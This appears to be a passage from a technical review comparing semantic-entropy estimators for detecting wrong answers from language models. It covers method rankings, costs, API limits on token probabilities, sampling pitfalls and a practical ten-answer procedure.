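For Mistral, the largest of the three models, P(True) scored 0.731 on Natural Questions. The Bayesian estimator scored lower with one answer (0.635) or two (0.705), but higher with four (0.762). P(True) also beat counting with two answers on all four question sets for Mistral, including SVAMP (0.843 against 0.793). This may mean that larger or newer models are better at judging their own answers, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

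The other baseline uses the log-probability of the low-temperature answer. It was the best score for Mistral on SQuAD with one or two answers (0.698) and on TriviaQA with one (0.672). Averaged over all combinations, it reached only 0.637, compared with 0.703 for the Bayesian estimate from one answer. The gap is odd because, with one answer, the Bayesian estimate also ranks questions by the probability of a single string. But the Bayesian estimate uses a string sampled at temperature 1, while the baseline uses one sampled at 0.1. If the software recorded probabilities after applying the temperature, the lower temperature would push the baseline's probabilities towards one, and they would separate questions poorly.

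When Ciosek and colleagues let the number of sampled answers vary by question, their estimator beat both baselines for the two Llama models at every average number of answers tested. For Mistral, it beat them only when the average was at least three answers per question.

### How many answers the method saves

The adaptive version uses 59% of the usual number of answers, but the figure is 53% in the abstract on the journal's listing of the paper by Ciosek and colleagues. Under either figure, five or six answers would replace ten.

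As a rough check using fixed budgets, the Bayesian estimator with five answers did slightly better on Natural Questions than length-normalised weighting with ten, for all three models (0.752 against 0.745, 0.760 against 0.756, and 0.780 against 0.779). On SQuAD it did slightly worse for all three, by 0.002 to 0.019. Varying the number of answers by question should help further, so a saving of around 40% is plausible on average but not for every task.

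The saving also leaves out the answers needed to learn the prior, up to 20,000 for each model and question set. At about four answers saved per question, it takes roughly 5,000 questions to make up for 20,000 answers. A company that runs the same kind of question through one model every day would soon reach that number, but a researcher testing a new model on a few hundred questions would not.

### A ranking of eleven methods

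McCabe and colleagues also tested how well the estimates detect wrong answers. They used the five models from their accuracy study and three question sets, with ten answers per question. The models were asked to answer in a single brief but complete sentence. GPT-4o-mini rated how consistent each low-temperature answer was with the reference answer, from 0 to 100. If a question had several reference answers, McCabe and colleagues used the highest rating.

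To combine the 15 pairs of model and question set into one ranking, they used the Bradley–Terry model, which was designed for tournaments. It gives each method a strength s, and the chance that method i beats method j is sᵢ/(sᵢ + sⱼ). A match consists of drawing one plausible AUROC for each of two methods, based on their margins of error, and seeing which is higher. The researchers simulated 100 matches for every two methods in each of the 15 pairs and calculated 95% intervals for the ranks:

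| Method | Rank |
|---|---|
| U_EigV, the eigenvalue-based count of meanings | 1–3 |
| Kernel language entropy | 1–3 |
| Hybrid alphabet size | 1–4 |
| Predictive entropy, over strings | 3–4 |
| Hybrid entropy | 4–5 |
| Semantic nearest neighbor entropy | 6 |
| Counted entropy | 7–11 |
| Chao–Shen entropy | 7–11 |
| Likelihood-weighted entropy | 7–11 |
| Number of clusters | 7–11 |
| Good–Turing alphabet size | 7–11 |

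These intervals are probably too narrow. The 1,500 simulated matches between each pair of methods come from only 15 measured comparisons. A Bradley–Terry model's intervals shrink as the number of matches grows, so simulating more matches would narrow them without adding evidence. A rank also doesn't show how much better one method is than another.

The ranking gives limited support to the idea that more accurate estimates catch more wrong answers. The hybrid entropy is the most accurate of the explicit entropy estimators and the best of them at detection. Chao–Shen's average squared error was a third lower than counting's, but both are in the bottom group for detection. The hybrid alphabet size, which doesn't estimate entropy, detects wrong answers at least as well as the hybrid entropy.

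The groups differ more clearly in the information their methods use. Four of the five methods at the bottom use only the cluster sizes, and the fifth, likelihood weighting, gives nearly the same shares as counting. Every method above them uses finer information. The eigenvalue count and the two hybrids use the entailment model's probabilities, kernel language entropy uses its three-way verdicts, nearest neighbor entropy uses word overlap between answers, and predictive entropy treats differently worded answers as different.

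### Why a count of meanings can beat the entropy

"Alphabet size estimators" can outperform entropy, but not simply because they count meanings. The plain number of clusters and the Good–Turing size also count meanings, and they perform no better than entropy computed from cluster counts. The eigenvalue count does better because it breaks ties.

Suppose all ten answers to a question are in one cluster, and the entailment model gives every pair of answers the same entailment probability a. If each answer entails itself with probability 1, the eigenvalue count is

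U_EigV = 10/(1 + 9a)

The eigenvalue count is 1.01 if a is 0.99 and 1.22 if a is 0.8, so it gives a higher score to the question whose answers match less clearly. Counting returns an entropy of zero in both cases. The hybrid entropy also distinguishes them to some extent. It is 0.009 for a = 0.99 and 0.163 for a = 0.8, although the sample contains only one meaning. Many questions have unanimous samples, so even a weak signal within that group can raise the AUROC noticeably.

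Kernel language entropy uses a similar graph of answers. For each pair of answers, the verdict in each direction adds 1 to their link if it is "entailment", 0.5 if it is "neutral" and nothing if it is "contradiction". The method then computes exp(−0.3L), where L is the graph's Laplacian matrix, rescales the result so that its eigenvalues sum to one, and calculates the entropy of those eigenvalues.

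Kernel language entropy has its clearest advantage when no two answers entail each other. Grouping by mutual entailment puts ten such answers in ten clusters, so counting gives an entropy of 2.303 whether the answers contradict each other or merely add different details. Kernel language entropy also gives 2.303 if every verdict is "contradiction", but about 1.30 if every verdict is "neutral". The distinction matters because ten statements about different aspects of a drug are less alarming than ten different doses.

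Kuhn and colleagues called the number of observed meanings "a reasonable uncertainty measure" in 2023, and later results support this. In Pan and colleagues' test with five answers, the number of clusters did slightly better than the entropy of the cluster shares. Ignoring cluster sizes therefore seems to do little harm when few answers are sampled.

Even the exact semantic entropy would be an imperfect detector of wrong answers. A model might give one meaning with probability 0.6 and ten others with probability 0.04 each, for an entropy of 1.594. On a second question, it might give three meanings with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, for an entropy of 1.089. If these probabilities match how often each meaning is right, the model's most likely answer is wrong 40% of the time on the first question and 60% of the time on the second. The first question has the higher entropy even though its answer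 is more likely to be right, and a more accurate estimate would reproduce this misleading ranking more reliably.

### Weighting against counting

Researchers have compared likelihood weighting with counting since the *Nature* paper and mostly found little difference. McCabe and colleagues report this result for both Farquhar and colleagues' experiments and the 2024 paper by Nikitin and colleagues that introduced kernel language entropy. In McCabe and colleagues' own ranking, both estimators have an interval of seventh to eleventh.

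In Ciosek and colleagues' results, whether weighting catches more wrong answers than counting depends heavily on the version of the weighting. With five answers, the length-normalised version averages 0.765, the same as counting. It is slightly ahead in seven of the 12 combinations and slightly behind in the other five.

With two answers, weighting by plain probabilities beats counting in all 12 combinations, by 0.019 on average. With five answers it loses in 10 of the 12, by 0.020 on average. The probabilities probably help with two answers because they separate the questions on which the answers differ, which counting scores equally. With more answers, counting breaks many of those ties, and a drawback of plain weights matters more, which is that they favour meanings the model can express in few ways.

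Using token probabilities only to rescale cluster weights therefore helps little. Using them as lower bounds gave the Bayesian estimator a clear lead with one or two sampled answers. Aichberger and colleagues likewise found that changing the formula improved detection more than searching for diverse answers did.

### Later comparisons

A second Bayesian method, from *Efficient Hallucination Detection* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), stops sampling once the estimate is certain enough. It searches for new meanings by perturbing answers and uses importance weights to correct for the search. On four question sets, Sun, Li and colleagues report that it needed about 50% fewer samples than existing methods when few samples were allowed, and improved AUROC by an average of 12.6% for the same number of samples.

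Whether 12.6% is a large gain depends on how many answers are sampled and on whether the figure is relative. In the results of Ciosek and colleagues, a simpler Bayesian estimator has an average AUROC 41% higher than counting with one answer, 11% higher with two and 2% higher with five. A relative gain of 12.6% is therefore about what that estimator achieves with two answers, and would be remarkable with ten.

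The people who propose an estimator usually also run the tests that favour it. The comparison of weighting with counting is more trustworthy because both Ciosek and colleagues and McCabe and colleagues were testing other people's methods. The high rank of kernel language entropy is also more trustworthy, because it beat or matched the scores that McCabe and colleagues proposed themselves. But their ranking doesn't include the Bayesian estimator, and the Bayesian experiments don't include kernel language entropy, the eigenvalue count or any correction for unseen meanings. Neither study therefore compares the strongest methods from both on the same answers.

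### Why the scores don't transfer between studies

The two studies' AUROCs can't be compared directly because the studies use different models, prompts, question sets, entailment models and definitions of a wrong answer. McCabe and colleagues list further variations in the literature. Most studies sample ten answers, but one uses twenty, and some change the prompt from one question set to the next. To mark answers, researchers have used word overlap with various thresholds, yes-or-no judgments or numerical ratings from a language model, and a similarity score based on word representations.

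Marking by word overlap depends on the length of the answer. Suppose the reference answer is "Paris" and the model replies "The capital of France is Paris." With "the" ignored, as is usual, one of the reply's five remaining words is in the reference, so its precision is 0.2 and its recall is 1. The F1 score is 0.33, so a threshold of 0.5 marks this correct answer as wrong. McCabe and colleagues chose a language model as judge partly because some models are wordier than others.

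This kind of error can also favour particular detectors. Long answers have low sequence probabilities, so scores based on those probabilities tend to be high for them. If the marking also treats long answers as wrong more often, the detector will seem to catch wrong answers when it is partly detecting length. That could inflate the results of the Bayesian estimator with one answer, though the effect should be small if the models mostly replied with a few words.

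Random marking errors make every detector look worse and the differences between detectors smaller. If half the answers are wrong and the marking is mistaken in a share e of cases, regardless of the score, the measured AUROC is

0.5 + (1 − 2e)(A − 0.5)

where A is the AUROC with perfect marking. With 10% errors, a detector that deserves 0.80 gets 0.74, and a lead of 0.020 shrinks to 0.016. A difference of 0.06 between two papers can therefore come entirely from the marking, and it is larger than most of the differences between estimators with five or more answers.

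Rankings can also change between studies. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, semantic entropy did much better than entropy over strings. McCabe and colleagues rank predictive entropy, which is also an entropy over strings, third or fourth, and likelihood-weighted semantic entropy no better than seventh. Grouping answers by meaning seems to have hurt in this later study, although it helped in the earlier one. The later study used newer models, a different entailment model and a different judge, and the results don't show which of these differences reversed the order.

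## Estimating semantic entropy through an API without probabilities

Most of these comparisons used open models that the researchers ran on their own machines, where they could record every token's probability and choose the temperature. Most people reach a commercial model through an application programming interface (API), which often returns only the answer. Pan and colleagues designed SHADE for this case but tested it on four open models.

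### Which APIs return probabilities

Some APIs return token probabilities as logarithms, called logprobs. Google added logprobs to Gemini on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*). The API can return them for each chosen token and its most likely alternatives.

Users of newer Gemini models have since complained on Google's developer forum that it no longer works. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, could not get logprobs from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash, although Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer reports that logprobs requests to two preview models worked until Vertex AI began rejecting them as unsupported. A later post in that thread says that logprobs had stopped working on Gemini 2.5 too, which conflicts with J_Kvt's account. According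 to *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, Google's newer Interactions API has no setting for requesting logprobs.

On OpenAI's forum, the complaints concern reasoning models, which work through a problem in hidden text before they answer. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer had to stop requesting logprobs when moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini, and a reply says that no reasoning model has offered them since o1-preview. With reasoning switched off, availability depends on the version. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user still gets logprobs from GPT-5.1, but requests to GPT-5.2 began to fail after working for a while. A reply reports errors on the GPT-5.4 series as well.

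Temperature is not always adjustable either. A user in *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models* writes that GPT-5.4 accepts a temperature setting by default but GPT-5.5 does not, and that more reasoning models accept one when reasoning effort is set to "none".

These are users' reports, and some of the failures may have been temporary faults. A single test request shows what a model returns today, but a detector that has to run for months should not depend on a feature that can disappear suddenly.

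### Why hidden reasoning favours counting

Turning off a model's reasoning to get probabilities changes the quantity being measured, because the model's answers may differ in meaning when it responds immediately but agree when it reasons first.

Even if an API returned probabilities for a reasoning model's visible answer, using them would make the estimates wrong. The probability of an answer to a question is an average over all the reasoning the model might do first, but the API could report only the answer's probability after one particular chain of reasoning. Suppose the reasoning leads to A in half of the runs and to B in the other half, and the model then writes its conclusion with probability 0.99. The true entropy is 0.693. After one answer, the Bayesian estimator would use 0.99 as a lower bound on that meaning's probability and, with two possible meanings, estimate an entropy of 0.03.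 After both answers had appeared, the two lower bounds would add up to 1.98, but probabilities can't total more than 1.

Counting avoids the problem because each complete run, including the reasoning, is one draw from the distribution that semantic entropy describes, so a cluster's share of the sampled answers is still an unbiased estimate of the cluster's probability.

### What each estimator needs

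| Method | What it needs besides the clusters | Works with text alone |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete estimator, Miller–Madow, jackknife | nothing | yes |
| Good–Turing, Chao–Shen | nothing | yes |
| Hybrid estimators, SHADE | entailment probabilities for every pair of answers | yes, with a suitable judge |
| Kernel language entropy | a three-way verdict for every pair of answers | yes |
| Dirichlet estimate without floors | a prior weight and a belief about the number of meanings | yes |
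| Dirichlet estimate with floors | sequence probabilities | no |
| Likelihood weighting, importance sampling | sequence probabilities | no |
| Evidential semantic entropy | sequence probabilities | no |

The hybrid estimators and SHADE need probabilities from the judge, but not from the answering model. A chat model that judges by replying "entailment" or "neutral" doesn't give those probabilities. McCabe and colleagues ran a small entailment model themselves, which gives a probability for each verdict, so the hybrid works for any answering model whose text they can collect.

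The published tables of Ciosek and colleagues don't include results for the Bayesian estimator without its floors, but for detection with up to five answers, a calculation can replace the test. The table shows the count-only estimate for every way five answers can split, assuming six possible meanings and a prior weight of 1.

| Cluster sizes | Discrete estimate | Count-only Dirichlet estimate |
|---|---|---|
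| 5 | 0 | 1.229 |
| 4, 1 | 0.500 | 1.346 |
| 3, 2 | 0.673 | 1.399 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 0.950 | 1.444 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 1.055 | 1.474 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1.332 | 1.520 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.609 | 1.565 |

The values differ greatly but the order is the same, so both scores have the same AUROC. Other prior weights and numbers of meanings change the values but not the order, because the estimate rises as the counts become more even, and each split in the list is more even than the one above it. Without the floors, the Bayesian estimator therefore can't detect more wrong answers than counting does with five or fewer sampled answers.

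With ten answers, the count-only Dirichlet and Chao–Shen estimates can rank samples in opposite orders. Counting gives clusters of 6, 2, 1 and 1 the same score as clusters of 4, 3 and 3. The Dirichlet estimate, with the same assumptions, is 1.403 for the first sample and 1.438 for the second. The Chao–Shen estimate is 1.423 for the first and 1.112 for the second, because the second has no singletons. Only a test on questions with known answers can show which order is more useful.

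### The cost of the answers and the comparisons

Grouping N answers by comparing every pair in both directions takes N(N−1) one-way entailment checks. Sampling the N answers brings the total to N² model calls.

| Answers | One-way checks, all pairs | Answers plus checks | Checks if all answers agree, one member per cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 25 | 8 |
| 10 | 90 | 100 | 18 |
| 20 | 380 | 400 | 38 |

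The last column assumes the usual shortcut of comparing each new answer with only one member of each existing cluster. The shortcut needs one comparison per answer after the first if all the answers agree, and saves no comparisons if they all differ.

Identical strings have the same meaning, so software can merge them before asking the judge. The ten answers of the worked example contain six distinct strings: a1, a2, b1, b2, c1 and d1. Comparing all pairs of distinct strings takes 30 checks instead of 90. Comparing each string, in that order, with one member per existing cluster takes nine comparisons of two checks each, or 18 checks. Seven of the nine comparisons find no match, and a comparison can stop if its first check fails, so the total can fall to 11. Merging also prevents an error that Ciosek and colleagues found in the *Nature* code, which sometimes put identical strings into different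 clusters.

The hybrid estimators, SHADE and kernel language entropy need the judge's output for every pair, so comparing each answer with only one member per cluster doesn't work for them. Merging identical strings still works, and it reduces the number of checks in the example to 30.

Another way to save calls is to convert each answer into a numerical representation and group the answers by distance, which takes ten conversions for ten answers. McCabe and colleagues compared the resulting groups with their human annotator's. At the strictest distance setting, this method agreed with the annotator on 82% of pairs for questions with several meanings and 77% for questions with one meaning, compared with 85% and 89% for the small entailment model. The saving is hard to justify, because a small entailment model takes little compute and the extra errors are largest on questions where the answering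 model is certain, where false clusters do the most harm.

The count-only Dirichlet estimate also needs the 20,000 training answers used to set its expected number of meanings. This step needs only the text of the answers, not their probabilities, but comparing every pair of answers to the same question takes up to 1.98 million entailment checks in total.

### When the answers are not independent draws

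All these estimators assume that the answers are independent draws from one distribution. An API user can't check this assumption directly, and it can fail in several ways.

A low temperature changes the distribution itself. At temperature T, the probability of each token becomes proportional to p^(1/T), which moves probability towards the most likely tokens. If a single token decides the meaning in the worked example, the true semantic entropy depends on the temperature as follows:

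| Temperature | True semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.429 |
| 0.85 | 1.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 |

No correction for unseen meanings can undo this, because those meanings have become rare in the distribution that produced the sample. Entropies measured at different temperatures are not comparable, and neither are the thresholds for flagging answers. If an API doesn't let the user set the temperature, comparisons between models may reflect their providers' settings.

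Many APIs also offer a top-p setting, which restricts each choice to the most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p. In the same example, a top-p of 0.9 keeps A, B, C and D and makes E and F impossible. The entropy falls to 1.149, and sampling more answers would never reveal the other two meanings. McCabe and colleagues did not use such restrictions.

Some software stores each reply and returns it when the same request arrives again, so repeated requests can produce copies instead of new answers. (Prompt caching, which many providers offer, stores only the processing of the question, and the model still draws a new answer.) Suppose five real answers have cluster sizes of 2, 1, 1 and 1, and the software returns each of them twice. The sample then appears to have ten answers, with cluster sizes of 4, 2, 2 and 2. The discrete estimate stays at 1.332, but the Chao–Shen estimate falls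 from 2.282 to 1.451 because no singletons remain. A fixed random seed can also produce copies. Asking for ten answers in one conversation has the opposite effect, since the model can see its earlier answers and may avoid repeating them.

An undated model name can also move to a newer version while a study is running. OpenAI's API reference, for example, lists the undated name "gpt-4o" beside dated versions from August and November 2024. If one version always gives one answer and its successor always gives another, a sample drawn half from each has an entropy of 0.693, although each version has an entropy of zero. Mixing versions can never lower the true entropy below the average of their entropies, and mixing two versions can raise it above that average by at most 0.693.

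Using a dated model version avoids silent changes, but the provider can still retire that version. McCabe and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5, the judge in the *Nature* study, with GPT-4o-mini because OpenAI was withdrawing the older model. Knowlton, Guha and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty-Guided Orchestration in Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems*, had to switch from Gemini 2.0 Flash to 2.5 Flash for their final experiments when Google retired 2.0 Flash. Results from before and after such a switch come from different distributions, so a detector needs new thresholds.

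### Tests with text alone

Farquhar and colleagues used the discrete estimator in the *Nature* study for GPT-4, whose API gave them only text. They had GPT-4 write short biographies and split them into factual claims. For each claim, they generated questions that the claim would answer, asked GPT-4 those questions and measured the spread of the new answers. Checking a long text this way takes several questions per claim and several answers per question, which multiplies the number of API calls.

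There is less evidence for newer commercial models, and it is less favourable. In Pawar and colleagues' tests, counting did about as well as guessing for GPT-5.4 on four of seven benchmarks, and the Chao–Shen correction would not have changed the score of any sample with a single cluster.

Knowlton and colleagues used counted semantic entropy to guide a system of several language models. A coordinating model, usually Gemini, assigned work to smaller models. For each response, the system drew four extra answers at temperature 0.85. The coordinator accepted a response if its entropy was at most 1.1 and its semantic density, a measure of how close the answers' numerical representations are, was at least 0.8. Otherwise it usually asked again or tried another model.

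With so few answers, the entropy threshold is very lenient. Four answers can have an entropy of 0, 0.562, 0.693, 1.040 or 1.386, so the entropy exceeds 1.1 only when all four answers have different meanings. Even if the original response counts as a fifth answer, at least four different meanings are needed. The questions in StrategyQA, one of the test sets, are yes-or-no. An even split between "yes" and "no" has an entropy of 0.693, so the entropy check could raise an alarm on this test set only if the judge also separated answers by their explanations.

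Accuracy with both measures rose from 70% to 78% on StrategyQA and from 19% to 41% on TruthfulQA. It fell from 68% to 54% on HotpotQA and from 55% to 45% on MuSiQue, which both require combining several facts. Knowlton and colleagues conclude that the measures help with ambiguous questions but not with missing facts. We can learn little about entropy alone from these results, since density could also trigger the extra work. The small models whose answers the system checked were also mostly open ones.

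For open models, discarding the probabilities seems to reduce performance only slightly. In McCabe and colleagues' comparison, the methods that shared the top ranks all use only the text of the answers, and likelihood weighting did no better than counting. It is less clear which text-only method is best. Kernel language entropy shared the top ranks in that comparison, but in Pan and colleagues' test it had a lower average AUROC than counting with five, eight and ten answers (0.671 against 0.705 with ten).

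### A procedure for ten answers

Someone who has only text can proceed as follows:

1. Choose a dated model version. Set the temperature to 1 and top-p to 1 if the API allows it, and record whatever it doesn't allow.
2. Send the question ten times within a short period, each time in a new conversation, without a fixed seed and with any storage of replies switched off.
3. Get the answer to be checked from a separate request at a low temperature. If the temperature is fixed, use an answer from the largest cluster.
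4. Merge identical strings and group the rest with an entailment model.
5. Compute the discrete and Chao–Shen estimates from the cluster sizes. If the entailment model gives probabilities for every pair, use the hybrid instead of Chao–Shen.
6. Report the cluster sizes along with the estimates, so that others can apply a different formula to the same sample.

For the worked example's clusters of 6, 2, 1 and 1, step 5 gives 1.089 by counting and 1.423 by Chao–Shen.

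When each answer is left out in turn, the discrete estimate ranges from 0.849 to 1.149 and the Chao–Shen estimate from 1.058 to 1.520. Both are lowest when C or D is left out, because the sample then has one fewer meaning. A reasonable report would be "four meanings in ten answers (6, 2, 1, 1), entropy 1.1 by counting and 1.4 after correction". A third decimal place would suggest more precision than ten answers can give. The count-only Dirichlet estimate belongs in the report only if the researcher has learned the belief about the number of meanings from similar questions, because otherwise the assumed number largely determines the result.

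If all ten answers agree, the discrete and Chao–Shen estimates are zero. The report should also give the 95% confidence upper limit on the total probability of all other meanings, which is 26%. That limit falls to 10% if 29 answers all agree and to 5% if 59 do. The strings themselves should also be checked, because although ten identical one-word answers are normal, ten identical long sentences at temperature 1 suggest that some software returned a stored reply.

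If all ten answers differ, the first thing to check is the grouping, since the judge may have separated answers that only add different details. If the answers do differ in meaning, the entropy estimates are of little use because the discrete estimate is at its maximum, Chao–Shen is undefined and the hybrid gives 3.54 for every such sample.

If ten sampled answers all differ in meaning, the model has at least 19 possible meanings, at 95% confidence. Repeats are least likely when all meanings are equally likely, and even then, ten answers drawn from 18 meanings would all differ only 4.4% of the time. The report can give this lower limit and put the question at the top of the list for checking. If the exact entropy matters, ten more answers will help. Once some meanings repeat, the Chao–Shen formula works again, and if all twenty answers differ, the lower limit rises to 71.
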